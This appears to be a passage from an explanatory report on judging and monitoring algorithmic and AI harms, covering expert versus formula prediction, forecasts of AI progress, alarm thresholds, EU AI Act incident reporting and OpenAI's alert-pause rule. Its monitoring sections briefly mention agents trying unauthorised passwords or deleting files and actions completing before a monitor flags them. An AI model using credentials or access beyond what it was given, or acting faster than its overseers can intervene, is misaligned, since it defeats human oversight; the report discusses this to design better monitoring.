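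A thorough assessment is slow and expensive, so Zhang and colleagues tried automating part of it with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The harms it suggested were about as meaningful as those from AHA!, but many of the 168 effects on rights that they examined were not. For example, the model described the right to health but labelled it the right to life. Today's models are far more capable, but a small organisation without a lawyer may still be unable to tell when they are wrong.

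### Judgement against formulas

Experts notice things that a formula leaves out, but they aren't necessarily good at combining what they notice into a prediction. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman compared a simple scale with a hospital's psychiatrists, who met to predict how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to shock therapy. The scale added up ratings on 30 items, some factual, such as how long the patient had been ill, and others impressionistic. The psychiatrists were right about 45% of the time and the scale about 81%. Staff also met to judge how the patients had done, which probably made the psychiatrists' predictions look more accurate than they were.

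In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing "clinical" prediction, in which an expert combines the information in their head, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combines it. The formula did at least as well as the expert in all but one or so of the studies. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, describes his analysis of how clinicians reason as even-handed.

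Many psychologists objected that a formula describes groups, whereas a clinician treats one person. Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because he either will or won't. Meehl replied that the odds matter even for a single event, since someone forced to play Russian roulette once would still care whether the revolver held one bullet or five.

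In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, mostly in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they were about equally good. The experts' experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interview data. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, in which he put the share of studies that favoured clinicians at no more than 5%, slightly below the range Grove and colleagues published.

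Formulas can still depend on expert judgement, since some of the items on Wittman's scale were expert impressions. *Personality Measurement Clinstix*, a set of university lecture notes, mentions a similar result from a study by Hillel Einhorn. Pathologists' overall ratings of cancer severity did not predict survival, but a formula that combined their ratings of individual features did. This suggests that an AI assessor should ask reviewers to rate several specific features of an incident and combine the ratings by a fixed rule, at least when the aim is prediction.

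*Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (2012) objects that these studies tested single decisions outside real clinics, and that attempts to bring formulas into practice have generally failed. A doctor who sees a patient every month can correct an early mistake, which a one-off comparison doesn't measure. The results also apply only to predictions that someone can eventually check, such as whether a welfare applicant will miss the rent, and so not to the question of whether the letter to Irene was degrading.

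### The broken-leg case

Meehl described one situation in which an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose the formula correctly predicts that a professor nearly always goes to the cinema on Tuesdays. This Tuesday, he has a broken leg. Broken legs are too rare to have affected the formula, but anyone who knows about this one can predict that he will probably stay at home.

But people treat too many cases as broken legs. CogSci Summaries quotes Meehl and two colleagues, Robyn Dawes and David Faust: "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". Almost every file contains something unusual, and a caseworker who overrides a score seldom finds out whether the override was right.

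Suppose the city's formula sorts 1,000 applications into honest and suspect. Twenty of them contain a fact like the broken leg, and the formula gets all twenty wrong. It gets 80% of the other 980 right, or 784. A caseworker who overrides it in just those twenty cases raises the total correct to 804. But suppose the caseworker also reverses 180 ordinary decisions because of oddities unrelated to the formula's mistakes. That corrects 36 errors and creates 144, so the total falls to 696, below the formula's 784. Only 56 of the 200 overrides were right. When both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. The city can check this by logging each override with its reason and following up the outcome.

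The errors usually aren't equally bad, which CogSci Summaries suggests may be a reason to prefer judgement. According to the lecture notes, however, a formula can account for this difference. If officials think a wrongful hold is three times as bad as a missed fraud, they can hold a payment only when the probability of fraud is above 75%. They still have to choose that ratio, but they can do so once, in public, instead of leaving it to each caseworker.

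Irene's pay in arrears looked like a broken leg, a rare exception to the formula, to the caseworker who first heard about it. Pay in arrears is common, so the city should add it to the formula. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg recommended this division of labour in *Man vs Model of Man* (1970), arguing that where good outcome data exist, people should look for new cues and let a formula combine them.

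### Bias and noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein separate two kinds of error. Bias is the average error, so a panel is biased if its estimates tend to miss in the same direction. Noise is unwanted variation among judgements that ought to be the same.

Suppose two panels of four reviewers estimate what share of applicants on hold miss their rent, and a survey later finds that 30% do.

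| | Estimates | Average | Bias | Noise (standard deviation) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 18%, 20%, 20%, 22% | 20% | −10 points | 1.4 points | 102 |
| Panel B | 16%, 26%, 34%, 44% | 30% | 0 | 10.3 points | 106 |

The mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, so it is 100 + 2 = 102 for panel A and 0 + 106 = 106 for panel B. Individual reviewers on the two panels are therefore about equally unreliable. Averaging the reviewers' scores removes panel B's error completely but leaves panel A 10 points too low. Before the survey, though, most officials would probably have trusted panel A because its members agreed.

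An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer by having several people judge the same cases separately. Kahneman and colleagues did this at an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% when pricing the same risk. The median difference was 55%. A city could do the same with 50 old files. This wouldn't detect bias, and the city shouldn't treat disagreements as noise when they matter, such as Somali speakers' objections to a chatbot's reply.

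### How well experts foresaw AI progress

Experts on AI risk can't yet compare their estimates of catastrophe with outcomes, but many have also predicted AI progress, and some of those predictions have come due. In 2022 a tournament collected forecasts from 169 specialists and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 of its 172 questions to resolve. These are the probabilities that the two groups gave to what AI went on to achieve:

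| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen. But all four depend on how fast AI improves in general, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about all technology, since they expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world got by 2024. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals did no better than two simple rules, predicting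 no change and extending the current trend.

Later forecasts of AI progress were also often too low. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward, and OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That summer, top forecasters still gave AI a 5% chance of solving one in 2026, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would reliably complete software tasks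 that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

A different group did better in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which covers 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for the top score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They were also close on three of the other four benchmarks. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, well below the actual $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of biological and similar risks to "high", which it did.

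Forecasts closer to actual harm have both underestimated and overestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, but tests showed it had by April 2025. Other forecasters then predicted the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI help would succeed. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of novices who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 17 virologists were the least accurate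 group, with a median forecast of 40%. The groups of forecasters were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain, but Parry and colleagues consider the ranking robust.

The two biology surveys are hard to reconcile. In the first, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the written test. AI had already matched them when the second survey began, yet the median estimate in that survey for a similar event was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after participants learned the trial's results. The two surveys had different participants, and some in the second may not have known that AI had matched the virologists. Even so, an organisation that had planned around the fivefold increase would have reason to doubt it.

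In the 2022 tournament, a good record on short-term questions did not show whose long-term warnings to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of existential risk. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for new kinds of tournament, acknowledges that long-term debates tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

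### Structures that improve judgement

The simplest improvement is to have reviewers write down their estimates before they talk. Suppose nine reviewers each make errors with a standard deviation of 12 points and no shared bias. If their errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 4 points. If an early speaker influences everyone, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that standard deviation rises to about 9 points, and adding more reviewers would hardly reduce it. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's.

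In 1999 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method, which the study of 272 AI risk experts used. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of first estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and level in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and level in two. Most of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew or would soon learn. Agreement after several rounds isn't by itself evidence of accuracy, since a panel can converge on a mistake.

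Scoring forecasts against outcomes gives people a reason to be honest and a chance to improve. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe.

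Scoring is little help in judging which experts forecast rare events well. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour the second expert by odds of only 1.09 to 1, and it would take about 330 years without one for the odds to reach 20 to 1. In the meantime, the only scores available are the experts' records on other questions, and the 2022 tournament gives little reason to think that experts who do well on those questions also forecast catastrophes well.

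Where evidence is this thin, experts can at least say how thin it is. Since 2010, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has asked its authors to report likelihood and confidence separately. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Confidence runs from very low to very high, depending on how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree. A city could use the confidence scale to report high confidence that payment holds cause missed rent, based on an experiment, and low confidence that they deter later claims, based on 30 interviews. Readers could then tell a 50% estimate based on years of data from one based on almost no evidence. However, David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that many readers took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

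AI can now easily supply additional estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems probably match superforecasters on ordinary questions, although the human results date from 2024. Alexander reports that AI forecasters also underestimate AI progress and have been weaker on conditional questions, such as how much a safeguard would reduce a risk. Assessors need answers to these conditional questions most. Asking one model nine times also doesn't produce nine independent estimates.

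### Who judges, and who pays them

A panel's answers depend on who is on it. The forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis came mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. A panel of labour economists would probably have given different answers, and so would a panel of welfare applicants, whom researchers seldom ask. Organisers can't remove this dependence, but they can publish how they chose the members and report each group's answers separately.

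Money is a more obvious source of bias. When a company surveys its own staff about whether a model is too dangerous to release, the respondents may own its shares. But a financial interest doesn't make someone wrong. Todd found that AI company leaders, whom many people accused of hype, had predicted recent progress better than most others and overestimated its speed only slightly. That record is weak evidence about how well they judge danger, because admitting danger could reduce their sales.

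Defenders of qualitative review reply that metrics have the same problem, because somebody chooses them and somebody pays for the measurement. A supplier that picks the one fairness metric its product does well on has exercised judgement in its own favour, even if every figure is correct. The figures can also be wrong. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors randomly assigned to some factories, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and subjected to spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

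The Gujarat auditors reported numbers, and the spot checks worked because someone else could measure the same chimney again. A second reviewer can't repeat an interview with Irene in the same way, but can read the transcript, apply the coding rules and check whether the finding follows. That is possible only if the first reviewer kept the transcript and Irene agreed to share it.

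## Continuous monitoring and when to raise an alarm

Interviews and case reviews take weeks, so a city can't use them to examine every welfare decision. It can instead count a few things every week and call in reviewers when a count looks wrong. Officials have to decide what to count and how far a count must move to trigger a review.

### The parts of a monitoring system

Suppose Irene Dacosta's city appoints a review officer who rereads the file of everyone whose payment it has just stopped. The officer doesn't see the fraud score, and cancels the hold if the file contains no good reason for it. The city stops about 40 payments a week, and the officer usually overturns four of those decisions. The city builds a monitoring system around this number:

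| Part | The city's choice |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of new holds that the review officer overturns |
| Baseline | 10%, because the officer overturned 200 of last year's 2,000 holds |
| Sampling | Every new hold, about 40 a week |
| Alert rule | Ten or more overturned holds in a week |
| Responder | The head of the benefits office, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | Start a case review within two working days, or resume all payments |

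Many dashboards have an indicator and a baseline but don't specify who should respond or by when. An alert may then go to twelve people who each assume someone else is dealing with it.

The baseline records what is usual, which may not be acceptable. Investigators eventually find no fraud in 75% of these cases, but the officer overturns only 10% of the holds because most unfounded suspicions aren't obvious from the file. If both figures stayed the same for ten years, the alarm might go off only by chance. The city therefore needs a limit on the level of harm, such as the cap of 500 wrongful accusations a year, as well as an alarm for changes.

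### Early signs and drift

A *lagging* indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as missed rent, while a *leading* indicator changes before the harm happens. If investigators leave and the city doesn't replace them, the number of open files per investigator rises first, then holds get longer, and some weeks later more people miss their rent. The same indicator can be both, as when overturned holds lag behind the stopped payments but give early warning of missed rent.

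Leading indicators give the city time to act only if they predict the harm. The city can check past records to see whether more people missed their rent in the months after caseloads rose.

Engineers often monitor *drift*, a change in the data that a model receives, because they can measure it the same day without waiting for outcomes. One common measure, which lenders use to check credit-scoring models, is the population stability index. For each category of applicant, it takes:

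(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

and adds up the results. If the share of applicants with pay in arrears rises from 5% to 15%, the index is 0.10 × ln 3 + (−0.10) × ln(0.85/0.95), or 0.12. Lenders often look into anything above 0.1. In this case they would be right to, because the model mistakes pay in arrears for fraud. But if the share of people who apply by phone rises from 5% to 15%, the index is also 0.12, and that change may harm nobody.

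Harm can also increase without any drift. When investigators leave, applicants wait twice as long for their money, even though the applications and scores look the same as before. A city that monitored only the model's inputs would miss the delay.

### A control chart for overturned holds

Even if nothing changes, the officer won't overturn exactly four holds every week. The engineer Walter Shewhart invented the control chart in 1924 to help factories tell this ordinary variation from a real change. The chart plots each week's rate against the baseline and an upper limit, usually set three standard deviations above it. For a baseline *p* and *n* holds a week:

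upper limit = *p* + 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.10 + 3√(0.10 × 0.90/40) = 0.242

With 40 holds, the rate first exceeds the 24.2% limit when the officer overturns ten, so the city set its alert at ten. In a holiday week with 20 holds, the limit would rise to 30%, because rates from smaller samples vary more.

Suppose the supplier updates the fraud model at the start of week 6:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
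|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned holds, out of 40 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Rate | 10% | 7.5% | 15% | 5% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 20% | 15% | 20% | 27.5% |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

The rule triggers an alarm in week 10. An official who reacted to every rise would have raised one in week 3, when nothing had changed. But the rate was above the baseline in every week from week 6 onwards, and the rule does not take this run into account because it is applied to each week separately.

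The last row comes from a cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Each week the city adds the number of overturned holds to the total and subtracts 6, which is halfway between the usual four and the eight it would expect if the rate doubled. The total never goes below zero. If the alarm is set to go off when the total reaches 5, it goes off in week 9, a week earlier than the ordinary chart's alarm.

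### Quick detection and false alarms

A lower limit detects a real rise sooner but also produces more false alarms. The figures below are averages, assuming that the officer's decisions are independent of one another:

| Alert rule | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise to 15% | Time to detect a rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more in a week | 24 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 9 or more in a week | 65 weeks | 7 weeks | 2 weeks |
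| 10 or more in a week | 197 weeks | 15 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Running total of 5 or more | about 290 weeks | 10 weeks | 3 weeks |

The running total beats the ten-a-week rule on every column, so the city should replace that rule. The choice between the running total and the eight-a-week rule is harder. If the rate rose to 15%, two more people a week would wrongly have their payments stopped. The eight-a-week rule would detect this six weeks sooner than the running total and spare about 12 people, but the benefits office would get about two false alarms a year. Most people would probably accept that if each false alarm took two days to investigate, but probably not if each one shut down the whole benefits system.

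Running more charts also produces more false alarms. A city with 30 independent charts, each of which gives a false alarm every 197 weeks on average, will get one about every seven weeks.

### When almost every alarm is false

False alarms become a much bigger problem when software searches for rare events one at a time. Suppose people have a million conversations a day with a company's chatbot, and 10 of them are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It produces:

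- 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000 false alarms

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of all conversations correctly. Reading the 1,009 flagged conversations takes 84 hours at five minutes each, or a day's work for 12 people. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about nine harmless conversations in a million.

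A second, slower check can reduce the number of conversations people have to read. If it forwards 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, readers receive about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones. Together, the two checks miss about 2 of the 10 harmful conversations, compared with 1 for the first check alone. Far more than 10 false alarms will get through if both checks make the same mistakes, such as flagging crime novelists who ask about poisons.

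People who hear mostly false alarms tend to stop responding to them. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, warned in 2013 that 85% to 99% of hospital alarm signals needed no action. Over three and a half years, it had received reports of 98 serious events connected with alarms, in 80 of which the patient died. A company can test whether the people who review its AI's conversations are still paying attention by occasionally including one it knows to be harmful.

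The company can't replace reading the alarms with tracking their total number because, as with the city's toxicity rate, most of the total is false alarms. If harmful conversations doubled to 20 a day, the company would need about 16 weeks of data to see the change clearly in the total. But the number of alarms that readers confirm would double from 9 to 18 a day, and the company would notice that within a few days.

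### Signals in drug safety

Drug regulators have combined statistics with reading reports for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects, and a computer looks for drugs that appear unusually often alongside a particular problem. As with AI incident databases, the share of cases that people report is unknown, so regulators compare reports with other reports.

Suppose a regulator has these reports about a new painkiller:

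| | Reports of liver injury | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | 12 | 200 | 6% |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

The proportional reporting ratio is 6% / 1%, or 6. Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and S. Davis proposed in 2001 that a signal should require at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a result unlikely to be chance. The painkiller easily meets all three conditions, since the regulator would have expected only two reports of liver injury.

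The ratio does not mean that the painkiller makes liver injury six times as likely. Doctors may have read a newspaper story about the drug and started reporting every liver problem they saw. The painkiller may also have few other side effects, so liver injuries make up a large share of its reports. Clinicians therefore read the 12 cases to check whether the injury began after the patient took the drug, whether the patient had hepatitis or drank heavily, and whether the liver recovered when the patient stopped taking the drug.

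When Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 new drugs in the UK, it produced 481 signals. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, which suggests that the method detects real ones. Another 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation.

Individual reports can lead to major decisions. Igho Onakpoya and colleagues studied 462 drugs that manufacturers or regulators withdrew because of side effects between 1953 and 2013, and found that case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals. But the withdrawals were slow, with the first coming a median of six years after the first report.

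Reports work best for unusual harms. The painkiller Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes in a large trial, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Similarly, people on welfare often miss their rent, so a landlord would have little reason to suspect that a fraud model was the cause.

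A regulator could calculate the same ratio for AI agents, for example by comparing agents on the share of reports that mention deleted files. The main difficulty is that a developer may update an agent every few weeks, while a drug's chemistry stays the same for years. Two hundred reports might cover ten versions, so each report would need to include the version used.

### What EU law requires, and when

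Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A supplier must report once it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. It has 10 days if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the European Commission's draft guidance lists early warning for authorities among the purposes of reporting.

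It is less clear when these duties begin. In 2025 the European Commission said that the reporting rules would apply from August 2026. The EU then amended the Act in July 2026. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the rules in Chapter III, which classify systems as high-risk and set out most of their suppliers' duties. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as welfare decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. But according to the European Commission's *Article 73*, incident reporting belongs to Chapter IX, which the EU did not postpone. The duty to report therefore seems to apply already, but the rules that determine which systems it covers do not yet apply. A supplier could plausibly argue that it has nothing to report until December 2027.

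The fraud system in Irene's city might have even longer to comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market in December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

Suppliers also lack some of the guidance they need. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans. By summer 2026 it had not published its final guidance on reporting incidents either, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

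Since August 2025, companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat more willing to submit one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, warns that future incidents may nevertheless fall outside the Act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

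The monitoring and reporting duties would catch different problems. If the share of overturned holds rose from 10% to 15%, the supplier would probably have no single serious incident to report. It would notice the rise only if its monitoring plan tracked this share and the city provided the data.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Companies can respond much faster to their own alarms. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a rule for training and testing the company's most capable models. When a highest-priority alert goes off, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

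OpenAI's rule requires a pause whenever teams can't rule out a problem, while most alert rules let work continue until someone shows that there is one. OpenAI's approach makes sense when a pause is cheap compared with the harm. Suppose one alert in 20 is real, the teams can't rule out any of them in time, and each pause costs $100,000. Pausing for all 20 costs $2 million, so the rule is worthwhile if stopping the one real problem prevents more than $2 million of damage.

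The rule leaves some room for judgement, because OpenAI "expects" a pause rather than making shutdown automatic, and the teams decide what counts as conclusive. A researcher whose experiment has been running for a month may accept less evidence than a security engineer would. OpenAI could show how strictly it applies the rule by publishing how many highest-priority alerts there were, how many led to a pause, and how many dismissed alerts turned out to be real.

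Thirty minutes is also a long time for software. When its monitoring flags a concern, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, so almost an hour could pass before a pause. An agent that acts every five seconds would take about 700 actions in that time.

### What monitoring misses

The city's indicators, like its dashboard, would miss Irene's unclaimed heating supplement. Even harms that people could report often go uncounted. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that, in the median study, 94% had gone unreported. Patients at least know they have taken a drug, whereas many people in Irene's position don't know an algorithm selected them.

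An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose two of the 40 people whose payments the city stops each week are Somali speakers, and after an update the officer overturns half of their holds instead of 10%. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 12%. Under the ten-a-week rule, the alarm would take about 70 weeks on average to go off. A separate chart for Somali speakers, covering ten weeks at a time, would have a 94% chance of exceeding its limit in the first full ten weeks. The city could make such a chart for every group it is worried about, but more charts would mean more false alarms. If a group has only two or three holds a year, there is too little data for a chart, and someone will have to read the files.

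Control charts also work only when harm happens repeatedly, and some harms are serious enough that a single case should raise an alarm. England's National Health Service keeps a list of "never events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, each of which requires an investigation. The city could likewise investigate any eviction during a payment hold. The investigation would come too late for the person evicted, but it may prevent further evictions.

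Even one attack that shuts down a power grid is too many, so a developer has to watch for earlier steps, such as an agent trying passwords nobody gave it. This works only if someone has anticipated the step and there is time to respond. OpenAI warns developers who use its monitoring service that an action may be complete before the monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping a request doesn't undo actions already taken. If the harm could happen before anyone reads the alert, the developer has to restrict what the agent can access before switching it on.

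## Combining metrics and review in a high-stakes decision

Deciding what an agent may access is harder than answering an alert, because the developer has no data from real use yet and may not get another chance if the decision is wrong. Such decisions justify a slow review. Organisations cannot review every decision this way, so they need a way to identify the ones that matter most.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

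A decision is high-stakes if the harm it could cause is severe, widespread or hard to reverse. The stakes also depend on whether anyone will have a later chance to correct the decision. The city can easily restart a payment it stopped by mistake, but it will do so only if someone looks at the file again.

| Decision | Possible harm | People affected | Can anyone reverse the harm? | Is there a later chance to correct the decision? |
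|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company publishes a powerful model for anyone to download | Deaths, if attackers use it | Possibly millions | No | No, because other people have copies |
| The city refuses one welfare application | Debt or eviction | One household | Partly | Yes, if the applicant can appeal in time |
| A supplier updates the fraud model overnight | Wrongful holds on payment | Any of 40,000 applicants a year | Partly | Only if somebody notices the change |

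Publishing the model is high-stakes in every respect. If the company kept it on its own servers, it could at least cut off access later.

A single refusal affects few people, but if it leads to an eviction, that harms the family just as much when no one else is evicted. Because the city can't convene a panel for every refusal, it can reserve full reviews for the rules it uses to refuse people, while having a second caseworker check each refusal and continuing to pay people while they appeal.

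The overnight update is easy to overlook because nobody at the city decides to make it. An engineer at the supplier changes a setting, and by morning the change applies to everyone. The city can require a named official to approve each update before it goes live.

AI developers also make high-stakes decisions before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Starting a training run, or letting staff use an unfinished model, may therefore need a review.

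### Limits, triggers and panels

Suppose the city tests each update on 2,000 old applications and counts how many the new version would treat differently. It could accept or reject the update based on this count alone, use the count to start a review, or give it to a panel along with other evidence.

With a fixed limit, the city might reject any update that changes more than 40 decisions. This works best when the metric tracks the harm closely and the same decision comes up often, or when the people deciding have a strong interest in approving. The supplier can get around the limit by splitting one large change into three updates that each alter 15 decisions. Whoever sets the limit can also change it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type and began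 preparing a new version of its safety framework. The pause suggests caution, but OpenAI would also write the new limits.

A trigger might require two caseworkers to read the affected files if the update changes 30 or more decisions. This is useful when the metric is easy to compute but imperfect and there are too few reviewers to look at everything. It also allows for the possibility that the decisions changed for a good reason, such as a change in the law. Managers can abuse a trigger by giving the caseworkers an afternoon for a week's reading, or by raising the threshold after a few false alarms. If an official is determined to install the update, the trigger may delay it by only a few days.

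A panel can weigh all the evidence together, including the count, the supplier's explanation, caseworkers' objections and interviews with applicants. This suits decisions that are rare, differ from one another and involve harms that have no numerical measure. But members can change what they treat as important once they know the results. If the test goes badly, a panel that wants the update can give the supplier's explanation more weight. Experts also tend to combine evidence less accurately than formulas do, so the panel should at least agree beforehand on which findings would rule out an update.

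The city can combine all of these methods. It could refuse any update that stops payments without giving applicants a reason, review any update that changes at least 30 decisions, and have a panel decide each year whether to keep the system.

### Where a review should start

The right level for a trigger depends on how much worse it is to miss a faulty update than to review a harmless one. Suppose harmless updates change 20 decisions on average and faulty ones 40. Both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, one update in ten is faulty, and a review always finds the fault. The trigger with the lowest expected cost is:

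trigger = (20 + 40)/2 + 10²/(40 − 20) × ln(9/*k*)

*k* is how many times worse it is to miss a faulty update than to do a needless review, and 9 is the number of harmless updates for every faulty one.

| Cost of a missed fault compared with a needless review | Start a review at | Needless reviews per 100 updates | Missed faults per 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 41 changed decisions | 2 | 5 |
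| 10 times as much | 29 | 15 | 1 or 2 |
| 100 times as much | 18 | 52 | Fewer than 1 |

If a missed fault were 1,000 times as harmful, the trigger for review would fall to about 6 changed decisions, and the city would review nine in ten harmless updates. At that point it might as well review every update and use the count only to decide which files to read first. This is a good reason to always require review before the most serious decisions.

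The formula doesn't determine *k*. Officials left to choose it themselves will probably set it too low, because the city pays for the reviews but missed faults harm people like Irene Dacosta. Applicants' representatives should be able to challenge the figure.

### Risk-informed regulation of nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used numbers and judgement together for decades. It calls its approach "risk-informed" to distinguish it from a "risk-based" one, in which the estimated risk alone would determine the decision. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes how the risk-informed approach works when the owner of a licensed plant wants to change the plant's design or operation.

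Suppose an owner wants to test two backup pumps every six months instead of every three. Analysts use event trees and fault trees to estimate how often the reactor core would be damaged, before and after the change. The NRC's response depends on the increase:

| Increase in core damage per million years of operation | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers the change, usually without needing the plant's total |
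| 1 to 10 | Considers it if the plant's total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Would not normally consider it |

If the estimate rises from 40 to 43, the increase is 3 and the total is well below 100, so the NRC will consider the request. The owner must make a similar comparison for large, early releases of radioactive material, with limits ten times stricter.

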